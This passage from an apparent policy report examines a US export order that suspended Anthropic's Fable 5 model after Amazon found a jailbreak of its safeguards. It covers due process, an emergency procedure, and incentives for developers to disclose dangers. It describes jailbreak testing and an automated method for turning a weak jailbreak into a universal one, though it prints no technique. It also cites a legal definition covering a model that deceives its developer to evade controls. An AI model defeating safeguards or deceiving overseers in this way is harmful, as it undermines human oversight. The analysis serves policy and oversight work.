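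4. **Protect defenders' access (hours 8 to 24).** If testers get past the filter and the danger is serious enough, the provider suspends the public version. The order should exempt named defenders from the start, with conditions such as closer monitoring and a ban on sharing accounts.

5. **Include the cloud resellers (with every change).** Each reseller has to apply a block at the same time as the developer, or attackers can simply switch platforms. The order should list every name under which a reseller offers the model.

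6. **Tell customers (within an hour of each change).** They need to know which model names have stopped working, what has replaced them and when to expect more news. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to look for indirect uses as well, including software that automatically adopts the newest model, and to record when they cut off access. They should also check that their contracts and data rules allow the substitute.

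7. **Check that the order worked (hours 24 to 72).** Independent testers open ordinary accounts on each platform and in several countries. Asking a model for its name is unreliable, so they should inspect the provider's routing records or set tasks that only the suspended model can do.

A narrow block needs more testing than a shutdown. If a technique still worked 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A tester who sees all 300 fail can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. Repeating one prompt 300 times would not be enough, since an attacker will change the wording. The testers should also count how many harmless requests the filter blocks and confirm that the exempted defenders can still log in.

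## Notice, reasons, review and lifting the order

After a provider shuts off a model, the people affected need to know the reason, how to answer the accusation and what would bring the model back. The government told Anthropic little of this in writing in June 2026. When this information is lacking, a mistaken order can last longer, because the people best able to spot the mistake do not know what they have to rebut.

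### What fairness asks of an urgent order

The US Constitution requires the government to follow fair procedure, known as due process, before it takes away anyone's liberty or property. In an emergency, some of that procedure can come afterwards. Even an urgent order can meet the following requirements within days, but the letter of 12 June met few of them.

| Requirement | What it involves | The letter of 12 June |
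|---|---|---|
| A stated standard | Developers know in advance what makes a model dangerous enough to restrict | Lutnick relied on a broad test of risk, with no technical threshold |
| Reasons | Officials give the facts that meet the standard, as far as secrecy allows | He cited a risk of military-intelligence use but did not describe the use |
| A chance to answer | The developer sees the evidence and has time to reply | Telephone calls the same afternoon |
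| An independent decision-maker | Someone other than the accuser reviews the order | Lutnick imposed, changed and ended the restriction |
| Equal treatment | Models with similar abilities face the same test | No public sign that officials tested rival models the same way |
| A route to lifting | The order has conditions for ending it and an end date | Anthropic could apply for licences, but Lutnick set no conditions or date |

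Just Security suggested at the time that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models might face similar limits. Similar complaints about BIS predate the dispute over Fable 5. Moloney (2025) argued that the bureau's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, often lacks transparency, involves long delays and gets little scrutiny from courts. Moloney wanted officials to give each listed company fact-based reasons and a realistic timetable for removal.

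The export regulations let a company appeal most BIS decisions to the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, within 45 days. But Kessler's boss, Lutnick, had signed the June letter himself, so Anthropic would have been asking Kessler to overrule him.

### The case for speed and secrecy

If officials had given Anthropic five days' notice, anyone who already knew the jailbreak would have had five days to use it, and news of the deadline would have given them a reason to hurry. A foreign intelligence service could have used the time to collect every exploit the model would write, and no later order could have recovered them. Courts accept this reasoning in other settings. In 1974 the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without warning, partly because the owner could otherwise have sailed it away.

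Governments can have good reasons to keep their evidence secret. A precise account of how a safeguard fails can teach others to defeat it. If officials learn from an intercepted message that a Chinese agency is buying access through a front company, they could lose the source by revealing the evidence. Even naming the users they are worried about would warn those users.

Wrongly suspending a hosted model is also easier to reverse than failing to suspend a dangerous one. The suspended model can return with its weights intact, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital. The developer earns money each day it prolongs the argument, and it knows more about its model than officials do. Judges rarely have the technical training or intelligence briefings to second-guess a finding about cyberattacks.

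These are good reasons to act before a hearing and to keep some evidence secret, but not to withhold the details of a flaw from the engineers who have to repair it. Speed also matters less once the model is offline. By the time Anthropic's staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, no customer could use Fable 5, so a hearing would have given attackers no extra time with it.

### What export law takes away

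Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It requires agencies to consult the public on most new rules and lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or legally mistaken. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts almost everything Commerce does under ECRA from both provisions. Anthropic therefore could not have gone to court simply to argue that the June letter was unreasonable.

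The main exception is that a company can have a formal hearing before Commerce fines it for breaking an export rule. Anthropic could have got a hearing by disobeying the letter, but a wilful violation of ECRA is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

Despite the exemption, a company can still bring constitutional claims. It can also claim that the agency acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers, though such claims seldom succeed. The leading case is *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. FedEx had paid two settlements for carrying items abroad without the required licences, and it argued that Commerce could not hold a company liable for violations the company did not know about. The court ruled against FedEx because a company must show that the agency plainly crossed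 a clear line that Congress had drawn, and ordinary errors of law or fact are not enough. The court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and the Supreme Court repeated the comparison in 2025.

Eleven days after the FedEx ruling, the D.C. Circuit read Commerce's powers even more broadly in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). A Chinese textile company objected that Commerce had put it on the Entity List over forced labour, even though the part of ECRA that creates the list does not mention human rights. The court thought the company was unlikely to win. It cited a clause that lets Commerce take any other action needed to carry out the law, unless a law prohibits it, and it deferred to the government on foreign affairs.

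These rulings weaken the main legal objections to the June letter. The argument that using a hosted model is not an export relies heavily on BIS's own regulations and advisory opinions, and in the textile case the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support an ultra vires claim. The same doubt applies to the argument that the military-intelligence provision covers only certain countries, because that provision is also a regulation.

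The objection that Commerce skipped the process for identifying emerging technology is stronger, because Congress required that process. But Commerce could reply that the military-intelligence provision was enough to support the letter. ECRA also requires the Secretary to "take into account" an emerging technology's likely users and existing lists of restricted countries when choosing a level of control for it. The requirement treated Canada like Russia, which suggests that Lutnick gave those factors little weight, but a court would probably ask only whether he had considered them.

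### The right to see the evidence

Anthropic would have had a better chance with a due process claim. Courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by using a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a worker who lost his disability benefits. They weigh:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the current procedure will produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
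3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Court decided that the worker, George Eldridge, was not entitled to a full hearing before his payments stopped. He could see the agency's evidence and answer it in writing, and if he won a later hearing he would get the missed payments.

The private interest in June was large because Anthropic lost sales of its newest product and its customers lost a tool. The risk of a mistake was also high because officials had about a day to judge a technical finding that experts later disputed. Writing a summary of the evidence would have taken little effort. The government had a strong interest in speed on 12 June and a much weaker one a week later. Anthropic had no guaranteed hearing afterwards and no obvious way to recover lost revenue. The balance therefore supports an order that takes effect immediately, as long as the developer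 gets the evidence and a chance to reply within days.

The closest precedent began in 2012, when Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted Ralls's access to the sites. President Obama then ordered the company to sell the projects. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but in *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit heard Ralls's due process claim anyway and ruled for the company.

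Under the Ralls decision, a company must at least learn of the action against it, see the evidence and have a chance to rebut it, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2014). Ralls had met officials and submitted material, but the court found this inadequate because the company could not address concerns it had not heard. The government could withhold classified information but not the unclassified evidence (Ropes & Gray, 2014).

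Anthropic's calls with officials resemble Ralls's meetings, because Amodei could argue his case but had to guess at much of the government's. Commerce could answer that Anthropic already had Amazon's report, which was probably the main evidence. But the letter's legal ground was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and Anthropic's having the report would not excuse withholding any unclassified evidence officials had about that.

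The same court strengthened this right in August 2026, two months after the letter. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a list of Chinese military companies without first showing it the evidence. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that Hesai should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to respond before the decision became final. To excuse the omission, the Pentagon would have needed to explain specifically why earlier notice would do harm, rather than appeal to national security in general. A jailbreak that was already spreading would probably justify delaying notice for a few days.

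However, a developer could win such a case by proving that officials had treated it unfairly and still have its model offline. The judges sent Hesai's case back for a fairer procedure but left the company on the list in the meantime.

Anthropic would also have to show that the letter took away something the Constitution protects. Four days before the Hesai ruling, the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim by the drone maker DJI in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. DOD* (2026). DJI had lost some customers after the Pentagon listed it but still led the world market. Hesai succeeded by arguing instead that the listing automatically shut it out of certain government contracts and funding.

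Anthropic's position is closer to Ralls's, since the letter directly limited what the company could do with its own property. The government would reply that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreigners, a principle the Supreme Court stated in 1904. That reply is less convincing for Anthropic's foreign staff and customers inside the United States.

### The questions from Congress

The bipartisan group of House members who questioned the legal basis for the order also asked Lutnick for much of what a court might have required. Their letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions. Among other things, the members wanted to know:

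- when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and how long they waited before sending the order;
- whether the company had received the facts and an opportunity to fix the problem;
- what criteria and timetable would govern a licence or the return of public access, and who would decide;
- whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers, or planned to;
- whether it would consult the public before applying the control more generally.

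The members thought Commerce had skipped a required public consultation. ECRA does require one, though not in the paragraph they cited. They asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hear sensitive material in a classified meeting.

No reply appears to be public. On the day a reply was due, Lutnick told Anthropic that it could restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Kessler answered a few of the questions when he testified in July, including the one about interagency review. The order has ended, but the question about the criteria for lifting it remains open. Lutnick did not explain how low the risk of diversion had to be.

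### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the only known lawsuit over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The defendants included Lutnick, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*. Anthropic was not a party. The Next Web reported that Legion had asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block while the case went on.

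Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. It alleged that the order exceeded ECRA and violated both the APA and the sanctions law IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). ECRA's exemption from the APA was an obstacle to the APA claim. Legion could have replied that the exemption protects only actions that ECRA authorises, and that this order was not one of them. A court would probably have rejected that reply, because accepting it would turn every claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers into an ordinary APA case.

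A customer also has a weaker due process claim than the developer. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government stopped funding the home, even though they might have to move, because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Commerce could have argued that it likewise acted against Anthropic and harmed Legion only indirectly, although the order directly restricted access for Legion's Canadian developers.

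Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, which would have made its response due in late August. No ruling in the case appears to be public.

The withdrawal gave the government a strong argument that the case was moot. A case is moot only if a court can no longer grant any effective relief, as the D.C. Circuit explained in DJI's case. DJI's suit survived because the Pentagon had listed the company again and the earlier listing might still be hurting its reputation, whereas Legion had its model back.

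Legion's best answer would have been that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government removed him from it, because officials had not shown they would not put him back for the same reasons. But Legion would have had to keep paying lawyers to argue about an order that no longer affected it.

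### Why Anthropic did not sue

Anthropic has apparently never explained publicly why it stayed out of court. It was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, so a general reluctance to sue the government doesn't explain the decision. In the Pentagon dispute, Congress had provided for judicial review, and Anthropic could keep selling its models to the public in the meantime. In June it had a much weaker legal route and no revenue from Fable 5 until the dispute ended.

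Negotiation also offered Anthropic more than a lawsuit did. Commerce could lift the order immediately, whereas a judge might only have required officials to share their evidence. Suing might have angered the people whose approval Anthropic needed for Fable 5 and later models. When reporters asked about Legion's case, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly. Anthropic had reason to say this whatever it thought of the order, because the administration could lift it.

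Other developers will face the same incentives. They will have the best evidence and the clearest right to sue, but also the most to gain from a quick settlement. Customers have more reason to sue but know less and have weaker claims. If the government withdraws each order before a judge rules, the limits of its power will stay unsettled. Review will be more reliable if it begins automatically than if the developer must request it.

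### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

One version of the charge of unfair treatment is that officials held Anthropic to a standard they did not apply to its competitors. The other is that they wanted to punish the company.

The evidence for unequal treatment is fairly strong. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 found the same flaws described in Amazon's report. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Officials could have tried Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5, but there is no public evidence that they did.

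The government can point to a real difference between the cases, since Amazon had reported a failure in Fable 5's safeguards and no similar report about GPT-5.5 is known to have reached the White House. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 too, and it complied. Anthropic had asked for more time, so the companies' choices may explain why only Anthropic received an order.

The evidence that the order was meant to punish Anthropic is more mixed. Defense Secretary Hegseth had celebrated the order, and *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge later called the Pentagon's own action against Anthropic "unlawful retaliation". But that ruling concerned a different department and decision, and Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals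 court has since sided with the Pentagon in the parallel case. Commerce also had its own concerns about a foreign partner's access to Mythos, and it ended the order within three weeks, whereas an administration determined to punish Anthropic could have kept it in place for much longer.

On the public record, officials probably treated Anthropic differently from its rivals, but it is much less clear that they meant to punish it. Unequal treatment alone would be hard to challenge. When DJI complained that the Pentagon had not listed other companies with similar ties to the Chinese government, the D.C. Circuit (2026) replied that officials need not investigate every comparable company before acting against one. They must explain a difference in treatment only if they have already taken a position on a similar case. Even that requirement would not normally apply to an export order, because it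 comes from the APA. Anthropic would have had to prove that officials were retaliating for its speech.

The DJI ruling is sensible for the first days of an emergency, when officials have evidence about only one model, but it is less persuasive once they have had time to run the same test on other models.

### How other emergency powers work

Congress has given safety agencies powers to act before hearing objections. Several of these powers have much clearer deadlines than the June letter did.

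| Power | When officials can act at once | First chance to object | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding a type of aircraft | An emergency affecting air safety | After the order | None, but airlines and manufacturers have 60 days to go to an appeals court |
| Suspending an airline's or pilot's certificate | An emergency affecting air safety | A petition within 48 hours to a separate agency | 5 days on whether there is an emergency; 60 days on the whole appeal |
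| Stopping sales of a food before a recall | A reasonable probability of serious illness or death from contamination or an undeclared allergen | A chance to recall the food voluntarily, then a hearing within 2 days of the order | None, but officials must cancel the order if the grounds are inadequate |
| Suspending approval of a drug | An imminent hazard to public health | An expedited hearing after the order | None |
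| An immediately effective nuclear order | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation is wilful | A motion to set aside the immediate effect | Agency staff must answer the motion within 5 days |
| The June letter to Anthropic | An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, or a need for interim controls | None specified | None |

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that an emergency order can begin on incomplete evidence. The second of two crashes, which together killed 346 people, happened on 10 March 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first saw no basis for grounding the plane, and China and the European Union acted before it did. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage suggested that the crashes might share a cause but before investigators had established what it was.

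The FAA grounded the plane for 20 months, far longer than Fable 5 was offline, but it handled the return more openly. In August 2020 it published the proposed repairs and invited comments. In November it lifted the order and required airlines to install new flight-control software and make other changes before each plane flew again. Lutnick's letters did not include a comparable list of requirements for Anthropic's customers.

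Food recall law is the closest match to what officials say they did in June. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must first give a company the chance to stop sales and recall the product itself. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop selling at once. The FDA issued its first mandatory recall order in April 2018, after a company in Las Vegas failed to recall kratom products contaminated with salmonella. Lutnick also acted after a request had failed, but a food company would have had a hearing two days after the order.

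The power to suspend a drug's approval is stronger but can be used in fewer circumstances. Only the health secretary can use it, and in 1977 the secretary suspended approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that had caused fatal side effects.

A company can challenge an immediate order from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion" or error. The commission then needs adequate evidence, meaning enough reliable information to convince a reasonably cautious person that the charges are true. This standard suits an emergency because it requires more than a tip but less than proof.

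A jailbreak is harder to assess than salmonella, which a laboratory can identify with a standard test. A final decision about a model may therefore need more time, but the first hearing should still have a set date. Aviation law also has an advantage over the food and nuclear procedures because pilots and airlines appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA.

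### A procedure with time limits

A procedure for AI models could combine the FAA's speed with the FDA's early hearing. The times below run from the order and assume that Congress has given officials power over the model and a judge the power to review how they use it.

1. **Emergency order (up to 7 days).** A senior official may suspend or limit a model on adequate evidence of serious harm that no narrower measure would prevent in time. The order names the model, the users it covers and the hour at which it expires. Officials can't issue a second emergency order on the same evidence.

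2. **Public notice (within 24 hours).** Customers learn which model is affected, the general type of danger and the expiry date. Officials may withhold the jailbreak technique.

3. **Evidence for the developer (within 24 hours).** The developer's engineers receive the unclassified evidence, including enough detail to reproduce the problem. Staff with security clearances receive a summary of the rest.

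4. **Reply and independent test (by day 4).** The developer answers in writing and proposes a repair. CAISI or another body that did not recommend the order repeats the finding and compares the model with its main rivals.

5. **Review by a judge (by day 7).** The review happens whether or not the developer asks for it. The judge hears secret evidence in a closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer argues against the government. The order continues only if the government shows that the danger is more likely real than not.

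6. **Longer order (up to 30 days).** Officials publish their reasons and the criteria for lifting the order. If a rival model fails the same test, they either restrict it too or explain the difference.

7. **Renewal or expiry.** The order ends automatically unless officials present new test results and the judge agrees to another 30 days.

8. **Lifting (at any time).** The developer can submit a repair whenever it is ready, and testers have 5 days to assess it. If they miss the deadline, the judge decides whether the order should continue. Vetted defenders can regain access before the public does.

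The criteria for lifting the order should be results a tester can measure. For a jailbreak, officials could require that the original technique and a set number of new variations fail, that the repaired model gives attackers no more help than other available models, and that the developer is watching for further attempts. Officials should not demand guardrails that nobody can bypass.

Under this procedure, Anthropic would have received the evidence by the evening of 13 June and replied by 16 June, and a judge would have ruled by 19 June. If the judge had found the evidence too weak, Fable 5 could have returned 11 days before the actual order ended. If the judge had found it convincing, he or she could have kept the model offline until 19 July, longer than Lutnick did. In either case, both sides would have known when the next decision was due.

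The greatest risk is that the deadline passes before testers have an answer, and a dangerous model goes back on sale. The judge should therefore be able to grant one short extension if testers are making progress and the possible harm is severe. A second risk is that judges accept secret evidence without scrutiny. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, is a partial precedent. Its judges handle classified material and can appoint outside experts, but they usually hear only from the government. A permanent lawyer to argue against the government would be more likely to expose a weak case.

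Commerce could adopt much of this without waiting for Congress. ECRA doesn't prevent it from putting an expiry date in an is-informed letter, sharing unclassified evidence within a day or publishing its criteria for lifting a restriction. Commerce could also ask an official outside BIS to review each letter, but only Congress can guarantee the review by a judge.

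## How intervention changes what developers disclose

Governments learn of many dangerous capabilities from the companies that build AI models or the partners that sell them. Those companies also lose the most when a government withdraws a model. If they expect a report to lead to a withdrawal, they may delay reporting, describe the danger vaguely or avoid the test that would reveal it. Withdrawing one dangerous model could therefore make it harder for governments to learn of dangerous capabilities in later ones.

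### What companies could learn from June 2026

The dispute over Fable 5 gave companies some reason to keep quiet. Officials cited Anthropic's own warnings about its technology against the company. Amazon's report led to an order that removed a product Amazon sold, made by a company it had invested in. Mowshowitz blamed Amazon for presenting the finding to officials without enough context. The next partner that finds a flaw might therefore tell only the developer.

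Companies also could not predict how officials would respond to a report, because the government had published no standard. Mowshowitz cites the lawyer Neil Chilson's argument that an approval process without standards is a "beauty contest" in which companies compete to please the regulator. Under such a process, a company on good terms with the White House has less to fear from reporting than other companies do.

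But companies could also conclude that they should report early. Anthropic lost Fable 5 after officials heard of a flaw from someone else and the company did not withdraw the model on request, not because of anything it had reported. When Anthropic disclosed at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, no known government action followed.

Anthropic then promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a public programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic did not mention payment when it announced the programme, although in 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. It also rewards people who find security flaws in its own systems.

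These promises are weak evidence that the order made Anthropic more open. The company published them on the day the government lifted the controls, and it risked new controls if it broke them.

### A simple model of the choice to report

An example with invented numbers shows why a developer can benefit from staying silent. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous capability in a model it has already released, and would lose 100 units if the model were suspended.

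- **If it reports the danger**, the government suspends the model with probability 0.5. The expected cost is 0.5 × 100 = 50.
- **If it stays silent**, someone else discovers the danger with probability 0.3, and the government then suspends the model with probability 0.6. The expected cost is 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18.

Silence costs a developer less than reporting, even though the government treats developers more harshly when it catches them hiding a danger. The government could make reporting cheaper than silence by reducing the risk of suspension after a report to below 0.18, or by fining developers for concealment. With a fine of F for each hidden danger discovered, the expected cost of silence would be 0.3 × (60 + F), which exceeds the expected cost of reporting, 50, once F is above about 107.

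| Change to the model | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 18 |
| Risk of suspension after a report falls to 0.15 | 15 | 18 |
| Fine of 110 for concealment | 50 | 51 |
| Chance of discovery rises to 0.85 | 50 | 51 |
| Suspension after a report costs only 35, because it is shorter | 17.5 | 18 |
| Risk of suspension after a report falls to 0.3, and concealment brings a fine of 50 | 30 | 33 |

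The last row combines two moderate changes, which may be easier to achieve than one extreme change. A government can hardly promise that it will almost never suspend a model after a report, since some reports will describe serious dangers.

Outsiders are much more likely to find a danger in a released model than in one the developer uses only internally. Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of launch, so a developer could reasonably expect outsiders to find a similar flaw. Developers are therefore most tempted to stay silent about internal models, where governments depend most on their word.

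Government testers with good access can raise the chance that a dangerous capability is found. Anthropic reported that testers from CAISI and UK AISI used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak of its safeguards into a universal one. But in the United States developers mostly grant this access voluntarily, and they could grant less if testing started to lead to orders to halt or restrict their models.

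### What the model leaves out

Concern for its reputation can lead a developer to disclose a dangerous capability or to hide it. Customers and investors may punish a company for a dangerous product, but they may punish it more for a cover-up. A company that has promised to be open also has more to lose if someone catches it hiding a danger.

**Legal liability** also has mixed effects on disclosure. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A developer that called a model safe while hiding a known danger would be more exposed to such a claim. But a frank report could give plaintiffs evidence they would not otherwise have.

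**Conscience** matters because the people who find a danger are often researchers who care about safety and do not bear the cost of a suspension. Some will insist that the developer report the danger, or will quit. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of New York's City Council then invited him to testify and urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward.

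Hiding a dangerous capability is riskier for a developer when competitors may report it, and they have a motive to do so because they gain when the government suspends another company's model. The same motive may lead a competitor to exaggerate, so officials need to reproduce what it reports. Reporting is also risky for a competitor if its own model has the same weakness.

The model also starts after the developer knows about the danger, so it leaves out the earlier decision whether to test for it. A developer that expects a report to cost 50 can avoid both the report and any charge of concealment by not running the test. A duty to report therefore works best alongside a duty to test.

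### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

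The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over handling the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than 2 million reports.

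That total does not show that immunity caused people to report. A change in Danish law gives better evidence. In 2001 Denmark required pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, made the reports confidential, and protected people from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. Nørbjerg (2003), of the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, wrote that controllers had filed about 15 reports a year under the old system and more than 900 in the first year of the new one.

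A sixtyfold rise in reports is too large to be explained by a sudden increase in mistakes. But Denmark introduced the duty, the confidentiality and the immunity together, so the figures cannot show which of them mattered most. They also don't show whether the additional reports prevented accidents.

Part of this approach would work for AI. Developers could report to technical staff who have no power to restrict models. CAISI could play NASA's role, but it answers to the same secretary as BIS, so developers might not trust that the two are separate. NASA's staff are also experts in the subject, and an expert intermediary might have prevented the confusion over how serious Amazon's finding was.

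Confidentiality would protect an engineer better than a company. Thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, but only about five companies make leading models, and an official could probably guess which one had sent an anonymous report. The FAA can also waive a pilot's punishment and still fix the hazard, but suspending a model is itself a safety measure, so a promise never to suspend a model after a report could leave the public in danger.

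### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. The deadline puts pressure on companies that would otherwise delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. It reported 376 flaws under this policy from 2019 to 2021, and the makers fixed about 93% of them. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021.

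Project Zero did not compare these results with similar flaws that had no deadline. Arora and colleagues (2010) came closer to measuring the effect of publicity by comparing companies under different degrees of pressure. They used records from SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, and CERT, a centre that coordinates disclosure. They estimated that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment, though some disclosed flaws may have been more urgent in ways the data did not capture.

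This is good evidence that outsiders can make a developer fix a problem faster, but it is less informative about whether a developer will reveal a problem that only it has found. Software companies also rarely have to fear what happened to Anthropic. When someone reports a flaw in Windows, the government expects Microsoft to fix it and does not normally halt sales.

Ninety days would be too long for a serious jailbreak, because attackers can use it as soon as they learn the prompt. A provider can usually add a filter to a hosted model within days. A researcher may also need to warn several developers at once, since the same technique can work on competing models.

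### Companies that audit themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers lower penalties to companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, a company can avoid all of the part of a fine that is based on the violation's seriousness. To qualify, it must have found the violation through a systematic audit, report it within 21 days and generally correct it within 60. A company that found the violation some other way can still have that part of the fine reduced by 75%. In either case, the EPA can recover any money the company gained from the violation.

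Short and Toffel (2008) studied which industrial facilities used this policy, comparing facilities with different enforcement histories in states with and without laws giving companies immunity for violations they disclosed. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity or if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Toffel and Short (2011) found that self-reporting facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance.

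These studies compare facilities that differ in other ways, so they do not fully isolate the effect of the rules. Companies that choose to report themselves may also be more conscientious to begin with. But the finding that both immunity and enforcement increase reporting is consistent with the model above, in which a developer compares what it would lose by reporting with what it would lose by getting caught.

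Companies that report their own violations may disclose minor ones and withhold serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically much less serious, and many concerned paperwork. An AI developer might similarly report many narrow jailbreaks but withhold a universal one. Regulators should therefore compare developers' reports with independent testers' findings, and should not treat a large number of reports as proof of candour.

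### Laws that require reports

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's definitions.

| Law | Deadline | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
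| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

None of these laws would clearly have required Anthropic to report Amazon's finding. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, but not a failed safeguard that has not yet hurt anyone. The EU duty also focuses on incidents that have caused serious harm.

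California's reporting duty may also leave out some leading models, because most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the computing threshold.

The American penalties are also small. In the model above, if a suspension costs a developer $100 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation would raise the expected cost of silence from $18 million to only $18.3 million. An EU fine could easily be large enough, because the maximum rises with the developer's turnover. But a large maximum has little effect if developers doubt that the Commission would find the hidden danger or impose the fine.

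California's law keeps incident reports out of public records but lets the state pass them to the federal government. A developer therefore has to consider that officials with the power to suspend its model may read its report. A better law would cover serious capability discoveries and safeguard failures before they cause harm and would specify what officials may do with a report.

### Whistleblowers and outside researchers

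Employees can disclose dangers that their company hides. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report that they reasonably believe the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a journalist or an independent evaluator. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

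EU law covers more people, including contractors and former employees. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, whether they go directly to the authorities or, in some circumstances, to the public. But the directive covers reports of lawbreaking, so it may not protect someone who reports a dangerous capability that breaks no law.

In a June 2024 letter published in full by VentureBeat, current and former AI company employees asked for wider protection, including an anonymous way to raise concerns with their company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The independent organisation would help when a regulator lacks technical staff or when an employee fears that officials will overreact. But a detailed warning sent to it may reveal the company's trade secrets or teach someone how to defeat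 a safeguard. A short list of approved evaluators with secure systems would reduce that risk.

A provider may close outside researchers' accounts because a test looks like an attack, and the researchers may also fear a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy does not stop a company from suing and does not clearly cover every kind of AI safety test. Researchers can report jailbreaks through Anthropic's HackerOne programme, but it does not give them a legal right to look for jailbreaks.

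### Leniency for prompt reporters

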